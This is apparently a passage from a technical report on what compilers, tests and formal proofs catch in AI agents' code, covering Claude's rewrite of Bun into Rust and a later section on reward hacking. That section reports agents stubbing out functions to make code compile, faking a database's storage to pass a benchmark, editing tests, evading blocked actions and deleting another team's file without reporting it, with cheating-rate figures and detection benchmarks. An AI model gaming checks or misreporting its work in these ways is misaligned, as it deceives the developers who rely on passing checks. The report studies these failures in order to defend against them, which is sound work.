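The agent repaired more programs when the type errors were more detailed, and type errors generally helped it more than failed tests alone. In 21 of the 60 broken programs, the checker detected the conflict on a different line from the mistake, once 44 lines away, which may explain why the extra detail helped. Compiler designers have long kept messages short because people skim long ones, and Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest adding a more detailed mode for agents. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) similarly found that structured compiler errors helped GPT-5 more than prompts in ordinary English when it wrote Idris,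 a language with dependent types.

When the agent fixed the type error, the program passed all its tests 97.9% of the time. This is limited evidence that code that compiles probably works, because the programs had been correct until the researchers added that single mistake. A model's own code may contain several mistakes, and only some of them will be type errors.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) studied errors in models' own code and found much lower success rates. Feedback led to a program that passed all its tests in only 12% to 15% of cases for six of the ten common kinds of compile error, and in 5% of cases for undeclared variables. A missing import takes one line to fix, but to fix an undeclared variable, the model has to work out what the value should have been and how the rest of the code uses it.

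### When type checks distract the agent

Armin Ronacher, who likes Rust and TypeScript, found in August 2025 that adding TypeScript's type check to his agent's coding loop made the agent perform worse. He blames the timing, because the agent checked types only after getting the code running, when it might already have been making type errors for a long time. It then tried repeatedly to fix them without making much progress, which used up much of its context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Checking after every edit used even more context.

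Complicated types made this worse, because some TypeScript libraries define types so intricate that the models could only guess what they meant. Ronacher had better results with Go, which has simple types and a compiler that refuses to build code that breaks the rules. His finding is therefore evidence against late checks and elaborate types more than against compilers in general. He based it on his own tests of models that are now more than a year old, and he gave no figures.

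A more recent experiment supports part of his explanation. Pyrefly's *Talk* (2026), a conference presentation by the developers of a Python type checker, compares agents that worked with and without type checks. In a company's well-typed code, the checks raised the success rate from about 80% to 84%, and the agents generally finished sooner. In open-source projects with few type annotations, the checks made no meaningful difference. The agents often turned to fixing type errors in nearby code instead of doing their task.

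Like Ronacher, the Pyrefly team found that checking only at the end was too late. But they got the best results by checking after every edit, which Ronacher thought wasted context. They sent the errors in a separate message and used a second, simpler agent to make sure the model dealt with them. Even a message that reported no errors helped, because the model then spent less time rechecking its work.

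The two groups of projects also differed in their tasks, type checkers and models, so better type annotations may not explain the whole difference. Given the same feedback, Claude tried to fix every error it saw, including irrelevant ones, while GPT Codex tended to focus on the task and needed pushing to deal with type errors.

### The same program in different languages

In March 2026, Endoh had Claude Opus 4.6 write a small version of Git, the program developers use to track changes to their code (*Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*). The model did this 20 times in each of 15 setups, first building a basic version and then adding features. Two setups added a type checker to an untyped language, which allows a direct comparison of the same language with and without type checking.

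| Setup | Average time | Average cost | Test runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 73 seconds | $0.36 | 40 of 40 |
| Ruby with type checker | 187 seconds | $0.84 | 40 of 40 |
| Python | 75 seconds | $0.38 | 40 of 40 |
| Python with type checker | 125 seconds | $0.57 | 40 of 40 |
| JavaScript | 81 seconds | $0.39 | 40 of 40 |
| TypeScript | 133 seconds | $0.62 | 40 of 40 |
| Rust | 114 seconds | $0.54 | 38 of 40 |

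Type checking clearly made the runs in this experiment slower and more expensive. The experiment can't show whether it made the code more correct, because the model passed the tests in 597 of 600 runs. The agent could also run those tests itself, so they had probably exposed most of the errors a type checker would have found. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, whereas the main argument for types concerns projects too large for an agent to read all the code.

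Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, acknowledges both limits and notes that code the tests never ran may still contain type errors. The extra cost for Python was 19 cents, which is very little if the checker prevents even an occasional failure in real use.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Comparing languages can't isolate the effect of the compiler, because languages such as Rust and Python differ in many other ways, including how much of each a model saw in training. A better experiment would keep the language, model and tasks the same and vary only the compiler feedback. TypeScript would work well because its programs can often run even when they fail the type check. The tasks should involve large, well-typed projects and include some that an agent can get wrong without making a type error, such as applying a discount to the wrong orders.

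Each task would go to three groups of agents. The first would get no type checks, the second would learn only whether the code passed, and the third would see the full error messages. All three would have the same budget and could run the same ordinary tests. The researchers would then judge the finished programs with a separate set of tests that no agent had seen.

If the second group did as well as the third, the messages would add nothing to a simple verdict and another try. If the third group did better, the messages would help the model repair its code. If the third group also made fewer mistakes like the discount error than the first, type errors would improve the model's logic too.

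The experiment would need about 1,400 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 84%, the difference that Pyrefly reports. Krishnamurthi and Flatt's design is the closest so far, but they made their 2,400 attempts on versions of just ten short programs, mainly with a small model that can run on a laptop.

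## Which errors get past each check?

In May 2026, about a million lines of new code passed Rust's compiler, a test suite with more than a million assertions and a review by AI models. At least 19 errors got past all three checks. The code was a new version of Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it from the language Zig. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has reason to present the project well. But he explains several of the errors in enough detail to work out which check could have caught them.

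### Why Bun left Zig

In Zig, as in C, programmers have to free memory themselves. They can write a cleanup step next to the line that reserves the memory, but must remember to do it every time. JavaScript frees memory automatically, and Bun has to handle both kinds of memory in one program, which caused many of its leaks and crashes. For example, if a program reset a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it, Bun used memory it had already freed.

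The team ran its tests with a tool that detects memory errors, and Sumner says a fuzzer ran around the clock, but the bugs kept appearing. He considered a strict style guide that would require the code to show which part of the program owns each piece of memory, but code reviewers would have had to enforce it, and reviewers miss things. Rust's compiler enforces ownership rules itself, and Sumner writes that compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide.

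### From 16,000 compiler errors to a passing test suite

Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year. Claude did it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner asked for a close translation so that people who knew the old code could still follow it. Before translating anything, Claude worked out, for every data structure, how long the memory it refers to has to last. Rust code, unlike Zig code, often has to state this explicitly.

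Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. They wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first.

Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. Sumner split the Rust version into about 100 packages to make it compile faster, but Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between packages. Once the agents had removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script saved the errors to files, and the 64 copies of Claude divided them up, about 250 each. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter issue about the project, that they worked from midnight to 11:30 a.m., while Sumner's team slept. Some copies replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones until Sumner changed their instructions.

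The agents used the compiler here more as a source of tasks than for back-and-forth feedback. Sumner let it run only at the start of each round, because 64 copies running at once would have interfered with each other. It still found thousands of mistakes without anyone running Bun or knowing what Bun does. But the first version that compiled crashed as soon as it started.

The test suite was written in TypeScript and tests Bun from the outside, so the same tests work on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 comparisons. When the suite first ran on the project's servers, 972 of about 4,200 test files failed, even though all the code compiled and the agents had fixed many failures on their own machine. Two days later, 23 files still failed. Sumner merged the new version on May 14, after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he checked that no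 one had skipped or deleted any.

A few of the failures had causes other than translation mistakes. One test checked that Bun gave an error message when it read a TOML configuration file with tables nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needs less memory for each level, so it read the whole file and failed the test.

### A bug that compiled cleanly

Bun can start other programs and read their output through a pipe, a channel between two programs. In simplified form, the translated code for closing a pipe looked like this:

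```
match output {
    Output::Pipe(pipe) => {
        pipe.close(free_pipe);
    }
    Output::File(file) => file.close(),
}
```

Bun leaves the closing to libuv, a library written in C. But libuv doesn't finish the job immediately. It keeps the pipe's address, lets Bun carry on, and comes back to the pipe a moment later. The result is a chain of events that nobody intended:

1. Bun asks libuv to close the pipe, and libuv keeps the pipe's address.
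2. The branch ends. The variable `pipe` owns its memory and has now gone out of scope, so Rust frees the memory.
3. libuv goes back to the address to finish closing the pipe, but the memory there may already hold something else.
4. libuv calls `free_pipe`, which frees the same memory a second time.

Sumner had moved to Rust to get rid of these errors. The compiler missed them because the borrow checker can't follow an address into a C library. Rust's automatic cleanup helped cause the bug. Zig has no such cleanup, so similarly structured Zig code would have freed the memory only once. A test could also easily have missed the bug, because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while, so the program appears to work.

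A second copy of Claude caught the memory bug before the merge. It saw only the changed lines, not the first copy's reasoning, and had been told to assume the code was wrong. The fix was to call `Box::leak`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory, so that only `free_pipe` frees it.

Sumner describes three bugs that reviewers caught this way and says there were many others. These bugs are good evidence that a model can find errors the compiler can't, but they don't show what share of the errors the reviewers found, and the reviewers missed at least 19. Category Labs reports that formal verification of its blockchain software exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, even on a high-effort setting.

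### Errors that got past everything

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion:

```
// Zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Each line adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it. The line then checks that the file ended up in the expected place. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so Bun always evaluates its argument, which adds the file. In Rust, `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which developers use to look for mistakes. Release builds, the faster versions that users get, leave out the whole line, so they don't add the file.

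The new code worked in debug builds but failed in release builds, where some pages using the React library stopped with an error instead of updating. The compiler accepted the code because the Rust line is valid and its types are right. A test could have caught the error only by running a release build with the right kind of React page and changing a file at the right moment. A proof would need a specification that requires the page to update, and most of Claude's theorems about the 123 open-source libraries had no comparable requirement.

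Another regression came from a single number. Bun stores long filenames in a list with room for 8,192 entries, and adds up to 4,095 further blocks when the list is full. Each block in the Zig version held 2,048 names. Claude put in 64 as a temporary value and never replaced it, so the limit fell from about 8.4 million names to

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Some real projects reached that limit and then hit a second bug, which Claude had copied from the Zig code. When the last block was full, Bun tried to use a position just past the end of its list of blocks. With the settings Bun used on Mac and Linux, the Zig version would have overwritten other memory. Rust checks such positions while the program runs, so the new version stopped instead.

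The compiler accepts the wrong value, 64, as well as the right one, 2,048, because both are whole numbers. Finding the error by testing would have required a project with more than 270,000 long filenames. But a person could have found it by searching for unfinished work, since Claude had explained in a comment next to the number that it was a stand-in.

A third mistake affected files in UTF-16, a format that stores text in units of two bytes. If a file had an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last one. The Rust function that replaced it crashed the program if such a file also started with a special pair of bytes, which is optional in UTF-16. Differential testing could have found the bug, but only about one file of random bytes in 131,000 starts with that pair and has an odd length. If the generator always adds the pair, about half the files expose the bug.

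### What the rewrite fixed

According to Sumner, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. They range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. The worst leak he describes lost about 3 MB every time a program used Bun to bundle its files. After bundling 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig, but didn't trust the result enough to merge it because Zig has no automatic cleanup.

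The difference between 128 and 19 doesn't measure the benefit of Rust. The team also improved its tool for finding leaks, which would have helped in Zig too. And the 19 are only the regressions people had found by early July, less than two months after the merge, when most users were still on the old version. Since the merge, fuzzers have run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 more proposed fixes. However, Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the new version since mid-June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed.

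About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are inside `unsafe` blocks. This share, a little under 4%, is much the same as in Android. Most of these blocks are a single line that calls a C library or uses an address from C++ code. But the code that can still misuse memory isn't limited to these blocks. About a fifth of Bun's own code is C++, and its JavaScript engine is a separate C++ project. The Rust compiler checks neither. Even in Rust, the lines that Sumner prints from the pipe bug don't contain the word `unsafe`, because the dangerous call is inside `close`.

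### Andrew Kelley's criticism

The day after Sumner's post, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, replied with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He isn't neutral either, since Bun was probably the best-known program written in Zig and used to give his foundation $60,000 a year. Kelley argues that Sumner offers a false choice between a style guide and a language feature, and that teams mainly get rid of bugs "by dedicating engineering resources to it." His example is TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, whose developers put in the time to find and remove their bugs.

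He also rejects the idea that a test suite could justify merging a million lines of code that people hadn't reviewed. He argues that the suite can't catch everything, since the Zig version had so many bugs despite it.

Kelley is right that the suite was not sufficient, as the 19 regressions confirm. But his question overlooks that the tests were meant to show that the new version still did what the old one did. Any bug left in the Zig version had already got past them, and many of those bugs were memory errors, which Rust's compiler is good at catching. Sumner also didn't rely on the tests alone. Two copies of Claude reviewed every line, and he read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. These checks were weakest where no test covered a behaviour and the reviewers misunderstood it, as happened with the assertion bug.

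The argument about engineering time is harder to judge. Nobody knows what would have happened if Sumner had spent 11 days and $165,000 on having 64 copies of Claude look for bugs in the Zig code. They would surely have found many. But new code would have introduced new memory errors, and someone would have had to keep looking for them, whereas the Rust compiler checks every later change automatically.

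The two men also disagree about facts. Kelley says Bun's team told him in calls that it was not fuzzing anything, which is hard to reconcile with Sumner's account of a fuzzer that ran around the clock. If Kelley is right, the Zig version had weaker tests than Sumner suggests, and the comparison makes Rust look better than it should. Kelley adds that Zig has long supported the optimization that Sumner credits for Bun's 2% to 5% speedup, and that the work to make Bun smaller had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner partly concedes this last point, attributing some of the reduction to changes in how the team builds Bun.

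Kelley's question about compile times matters for agents because they have to wait for the compiler too. Zig's compiler, which is about as large as Bun was before the rewrite, builds from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuilds in 90 milliseconds after a small change. Sumner gives no comparable build times for Bun.

Gergely thinks other teams could copy the method if they have an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code well, but many projects have neither.

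### Errors that proofs exposed in Python

Nobody has tried to prove the new Bun correct, but other researchers have tried to do this for parts of CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean, line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about it. A function counted as finished only after a second agent had checked the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had led to 418 bug reports, about one for every ten functions. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

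CPython has a large test suite and millions of users, so these bugs had survived extensive testing. They tend to occur in cases that hardly anyone would think to try. In one example from Andrews and Zhang, an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching the dictionary for it. Python lets programmers write their own code to decide whether two objects are equal. This code runs during the search and can delete entries from the same dictionary. If the C code then continues without accounting for the change, it may read memory that no longer belongs to the dictionary.

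In several bugs in the Zig version of Bun, a user's JavaScript changed a table that Bun was still using. In safe Rust, the borrow checker rejects such code, and an attempt to prove the C function correct fails at the same case.

The tests in this project matter as much as the proofs. A theorem about the Lean copy applies to Python only if the copy behaves like the original. Lean can't check this, because it isn't given the C code.

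### Errors that get past a proof

The project behind the 123 library proofs also produced a small interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language. OpenNET reports that Anthropic used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The interpreter and CPython then gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases, but they show how a program can meet its specification on every input and still differ from the software it is meant to imitate.

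When kirancodes ran a fuzzer 105 million times on lean-zip, a verified compression library, the library's own code produced no memory errors. The fuzzer found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

Errors can also get through because the checker has a bug. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program in safe Rust that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler should reject this program, but it accepted it for more than seven years. Claude found the bug while trying to prove that safe Rust code can't break the language's rules about types. Claude also found more than 100 flaws in a part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core.

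Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors that break a program's own unwritten rules. Tools can easily recognise a crash, but a program that breaks an unwritten rule usually keeps running. The company tried four ways of using models to find such bugs, and the two simplest worked best. According to Faisal, these were having an agent read the code for flaws, and having it attempt an informal proof and look at where the argument fails.

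### How often each kind of error occurs

Case studies can't show how common these errors are. Gao, Bird and Barr published the best-known estimate for type errors in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017). They took a sample of fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects, added type annotations by hand to the code from just before each fix, and ran two type checkers on it, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each would have caught about 15% of the bugs.

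This figure probably understates how much type checkers help a project. The sample contains only bugs that had survived testing and review, and programmers normally see type errors much earlier, while writing the code. Both checkers have also improved since 2017. Still, types of that sort would not have prevented most of the bugs that reached the public. People wrote all of the code in the sample, and nobody knows whether the share is similar for code written by agents. An agent that compiles its code after every change should leave few type errors, so a larger share of its remaining bugs should be of other kinds.

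The table applies when the code is in Rust, the tests are ordinary ones written in advance, and any proof covers the compiled program.

| Kind of error | Compiler | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the wrong type | catches it | catch it if that line runs | catches it if it breaks the specification |
| Use of freed memory in safe Rust | catches it, apart from rare compiler bugs | often miss it | catches it if the specification requires memory safety |
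| Use of freed memory through a C library (Bun's pipe) | misses it | often miss it | catches it if the proof includes the library |
| Step missing from release builds (`debug_assert!`) | misses it | catch it only if they run a release build | catches it if the specification requires the step's effect |
| Wrong number (64 instead of 2,048) | misses it | catch it only with a very large project | catches it if the specification sets the limit |
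| Crash on a rare input (odd number of bytes) | misses it | depends on the choice of inputs | catches it if the specification rules out crashes |
| Misread request (a sale on orders of $100 or more, not over $100) | misses it | miss it if their author misread the request too | misses it if the specification has the same mistake |
| Slow page or hidden button | misses it | catch it if someone thought to test for it | misses it, since specifications rarely cover this |
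| Bug in the software that runs the program | misses it | can catch it | misses it unless the proof covers that software |

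## Can a model pass a check without doing the work?

Most of the errors that got into Bun were accidental. But a program can also pass a check because a model found a way to pass it without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

### Why a good check gets worse when a model optimizes for it

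If a programmer writes a sorting function and it passes ten tests, it almost certainly does sort, because the programmer had no reason to write one that recognises the ten test lists and returns stored answers. The same tests are weaker evidence when the code comes from an agent that will accept anything that passes.

An agent can start by attempting the task properly and still produce a shortcut, because it keeps trying until something passes. On a hard task, it may find a shortcut that passes the tests long before it finds a correct program. A more capable model solves the task more often, but it may also find more shortcuts.

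Training can make models more likely to pass checks without doing the work. Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Compilers, tests and proof checkers are convenient for assigning rewards because they can grade millions of attempts without human help. But a shortcut that passes the check gets the same reward as doing the work. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

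Training can quickly make cheating common. In one simple method, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them. Suppose the model cheats in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, but passes only 25% of the time when it works honestly. Cheats then make up 3.9% of the passing attempts, so the model cheats about that often after one round of training. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by four, and after five rounds the model cheats in 91% of its attempts.

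Over those five rounds, the pass rate rises from 26% to 93%, while the share of attempts that really solve the task falls from 25% to 2%. In practice, the model would also get better at honest work, which would slow the spread of cheating, but nobody could tell from the pass rate alone whether the model was getting better at the work or at cheating.

The habit may also spread beyond the training tasks. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* warns that cheating that does little damage in training could carry over to high-stakes work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

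### Functions that compiled but did nothing

When Jarred Sumner's agents began fixing the compiler errors in the new version of Bun, he gave them the goal "let's get all the crates to compile." (A crate is a Rust package.) Claude took this to mean it should stub out the functions that had errors, replacing their contents with placeholders. For example, a function that should read a configuration file and return the settings could be replaced with a stub that returns empty settings. The stub has the right type, so the compiler error disappears.

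Claude explained its workarounds in long comments. Sumner, who was reading the agents' output, found the length of these comments suspicious. He told the copies of Claude that reviewed the changes to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and to require that the code be fixed instead. He reports that the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

The rule may have worked partly because he gave it to reviewers who hadn't written the code and could reject it. Telling a model not to cheat is less reliable. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

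Sumner's rule also depended on Claude being open about its shortcuts. The temporary value of 64 that later broke large projects had only a short comment, and it wasn't caught. If a developer used such a rule as a training reward, a model could learn to write stubs without commenting on them.

Escape hatches are easier to control because a search can find them by name. A project can ban `unsafe` in Rust or `any` in TypeScript, or count them and require a person to approve any increase. Sumner counts about 13,000 uses of `unsafe` in Bun and expects the number to fall. He couldn't have counted them in the old version, because Zig has no such keyword. Automatic style checkers can also reject Rust's standard markers for unfinished code. They can't recognise a stub made of ordinary code, such as a function that always returns an empty list, but a test that depends on the function's result will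 fail.

### A database that stored nothing

Tests have a similar weakness. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an example that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at the AI Conference in 2026. A coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests.

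The agent's new database program no longer stored anything. The agent had found a pattern in the test data, and the program used it to calculate each value the benchmark asked for. If a benchmark always saved "value-17" under the name "17", for example, a program could work out the value from the name alone. Data that didn't follow the pattern, such as a customer's address, would have been lost.

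*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Stoica et al., 2026) uses two terms for what went wrong in such cases. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had told the agent that the database must keep whatever its users give it, because any engineer would take that for granted. A model gap is a difference between the conditions a check assumes and those the program will meet. The benchmark used predictable values, but real users will enter unpredictable ones.

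The two gaps needed separate fixes. A written requirement to store the data would have made the agent's program clearly wrong, but the program would still have passed. Random values would have made the trick practically impossible, since the chance of guessing even one random 64-bit number is about 1 in 18 quintillion. But a program that kept the values only in temporary memory would still have passed, and it would have lost everything in a power cut. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives surviving a crash as an example of a requirement that people forget to write down.

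Agents sometimes change the tests or the code that runs them. The obvious defence is to keep the tests where the agent can't edit them and have the gate run its own copy. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark that detects tampering by agents as they train machine learning models. Each attempt starts in a fresh workspace, and the software records every change to the code and every file the agent opens. These records can show whether an agent rewrote the calculation of its own score or read data it wasn't supposed to see.

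Locked tests don't stop an agent from writing code that handles only those tests, so projects can also keep some tests hidden. But hidden tests are better at rejecting such code than at identifying cheating. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files to detect cheating. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little, probably because code with honest mistakes fails them too. Hidden tests also need to check only what the task description asks for, or they will reject correct work, as the test that required the name `get_annotation` did.

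Blocking one shortcut can lead an agent to look for another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Lorica therefore recommends setting limits outside the model, such as withholding a password instead of telling the agent not to use it.

Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When the cheat they saw had been rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still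 cheated. A project with many agents should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as refuse to merge them.

### Proofs with missing steps or weaker claims

An author can avoid proving a result in Lean by using the placeholder "sorry", or by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and deriving the result from it. Both are legitimate while a proof is in progress. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the special one behind "sorry", and Rocq has a similar command. An automated check can run the command on every theorem and reject any that depends on an axiom outside a short approved list.

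The list doesn't show whether the theorem is worth proving. Take the specification for sorting, and add one condition:

*for every list l that is already ordered, f(l) is a rearrangement of l, and f(l) is ordered.*

A function that returns its input unchanged now satisfies the specification. The proof is short and valid and uses no suspicious axioms.

Extra conditions can be hard to notice in a long proof. Lorica describes a comparison between a written OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and its translation into Lean. In one place, Lean had accepted a theorem that needed a stronger assumption than the one on paper, and so proved a weaker result. The researchers who found this didn't conclude that the written proof was wrong, and nothing suggests that a model was trying to cheat.

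The defence is to have the specification, which states what the program must do, set by a person or by a separate agent that gains nothing from a theorem that is easy to prove. The agent that writes the proof can't change the specification, but it can report that the specification is wrong or impossible to meet. Whoever set the specification then decides whether to change it.

### How VeriBench tries to exclude trivial theorems

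Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* tests whether agents can choose worthwhile theorems for themselves. In each of its 884 tasks, an agent gets a Python program and has to write a Lean version with tests, specifications and theorems. The score depends on whether the file compiles, whether it contains real theorems with proofs, and how much of a hidden reference file the theorems cover. An agent that does badly on any of these gets a low score.

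Human reviewers rejected drafts of the reference files whose theorems would be true of any program, or that stated the same property twice under different names. The reviewers also required at least three distinct properties for each task.

The benchmark includes 227 pairs of programs, one with a security flaw and one without. In one pair, a function copies data into a block of memory. The safe version first checks that the data will fit. A theorem that only describes the copied data would be true of both versions. The reference theorem states that if the copy succeeds, the data was no longer than the block, which is false of a version that never checks the length.

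However, a function that always refuses to copy also satisfies that theorem, because it never succeeds. Another theorem, stating that the function copies the data when there is room, would rule it out. A useful test of any specification is to try it on several wrong programs, including some that do nothing, and see which it rejects.

| Agent | Files that compile | Theorems without "sorry" | Reference covered |
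|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11% | 10% |

Both models are now well behind the best, but the results show that a Lean file can compile while proving very little. They don't show how often the agents cheated, because an agent that writes "sorry" has openly marked a gap, and one that states a weak theorem may not know a better one. The results are also limited because a language model estimated the coverage, and VeriBench's description is inconsistent about whether all the reference proofs are complete.

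### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test ran 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of these figures with others from InternetUA.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
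| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The low rates suggest that companies can build very capable agents that seldom cheat on tasks like these. But the rates are averages across scenarios, so a model with a rate of 4% might cheat in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24.

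Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers much more than code that slips past a compiler or a test. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

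How often models cheat varies greatly with the task. MIRI cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Many measurements also depend on detecting the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read what each agent did, and describes its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

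*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that problem with tasks that nobody can pass honestly. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the descriptions. If the task is to add two numbers, for example, a test might require 2 + 2 to give 5. An honest agent follows the description and fails, or points out the contradiction. Any pass means that the agent ignored the description, edited the tests or wrote code especially for them, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The result is fair only if the agent knows that the description takes priority, because in real projects the description is sometimes wrong and the tests are right.

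A model may cheat more on an impossible task than on an ordinary one, because honest work can't succeed. Efroni's benchmark instead plants shortcuts in real programming tasks that an agent can also solve properly. It automatically detects when an agent takes a shortcut, so it measures how often models cheat when they could have solved the task honestly.

### Whether proofs are harder to cheat

With a fixed specification, proofs are harder to cheat than tests. Suppose the specification for Stoica's database had required every request to return the last value saved under that name. The agent's program could pass a benchmark with predictable values, but nobody could have proved that it met this specification, because the specification covers every value a user might save. If a gate also lists the proof's assumptions, an agent would have to exploit a flaw in the proof checker to cheat.

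Much of this advantage disappears if the agent writes the specification, because it can then choose a theorem that is easy to prove, just as an agent that writes its own tests can choose easy ones. If a developer rewarded a model for proving theorems of its own choice, trivial theorems would always pass, and training would make them more common, like the cheats in the earlier calculation.

No published experiment has measured how much cheating moves from the proof to the specification. The design of *ImpossibleBench* would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give agents a sorting function that drops duplicates, forbid any change to it, and ask for a proof that it always returns an ordered rearrangement of its input. The claim is false, so no valid proof exists. One group of agents would have to prove that the function meets the specification as written, while another could edit the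 specification. Researchers would tell both groups to report the claim if they found it false. A third group would get impossible tests that it could edit.

If agents switch to cheating on the specification, the first group should almost never get a proof accepted, while the second should cheat about as often as the third. The researchers would have to read what the agents reported as well as what the checker accepted, because an agent that proves the result only for lists without duplicates has done useful work if it explains that the original claim was false, but has cheated if it says the function is correct.

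## What an accepted program still takes on trust

An honest agent can write a program and prove a theorem about it, and the program can still fail. Boris Cherny posted about bugs that Claude had found by describing one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others replied that nobody knows what such proofs verify.

Tolmach and Klaus, writing for the company Runtime Verification, call this backlash half right. They grant the enthusiasts that the bugs were real, and that AI has made proofs feasible that nobody would have attempted a few years ago. They also consider a formal description of a program useful without any proof, because a fuzzer can compare the program with it. But a checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The checker can't verify that the definitions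 describe the real program, or that the theorem is the one people want proved. Tolmach and Klaus object to "vibe-formalization", in which a model writes the definitions and the theorem and nobody reviews them.

The checker and the software and hardware it runs on may also be faulty. The table lists these layers of the trusted base for three kinds of accepted program.

| Layer | lean-zip, a compressor written in Lean | Lean copy of CPython | Ordinary Rust program |
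|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | decompressing returns the original | theorems about each function | Rust's rules on types and memory |
| Model of the program and its surroundings | the Lean code is the program, but its proofs assume enough memory | an agent's translation of the C code | declarations that describe any C libraries it calls |
| Checker | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel | type checker and borrow checker |
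| Beneath | Lean's compiler and runtime, operating system, processor | C compiler, operating system, processor | rest of the compiler, standard library, operating system, processor |

### A compressor that compresses nothing

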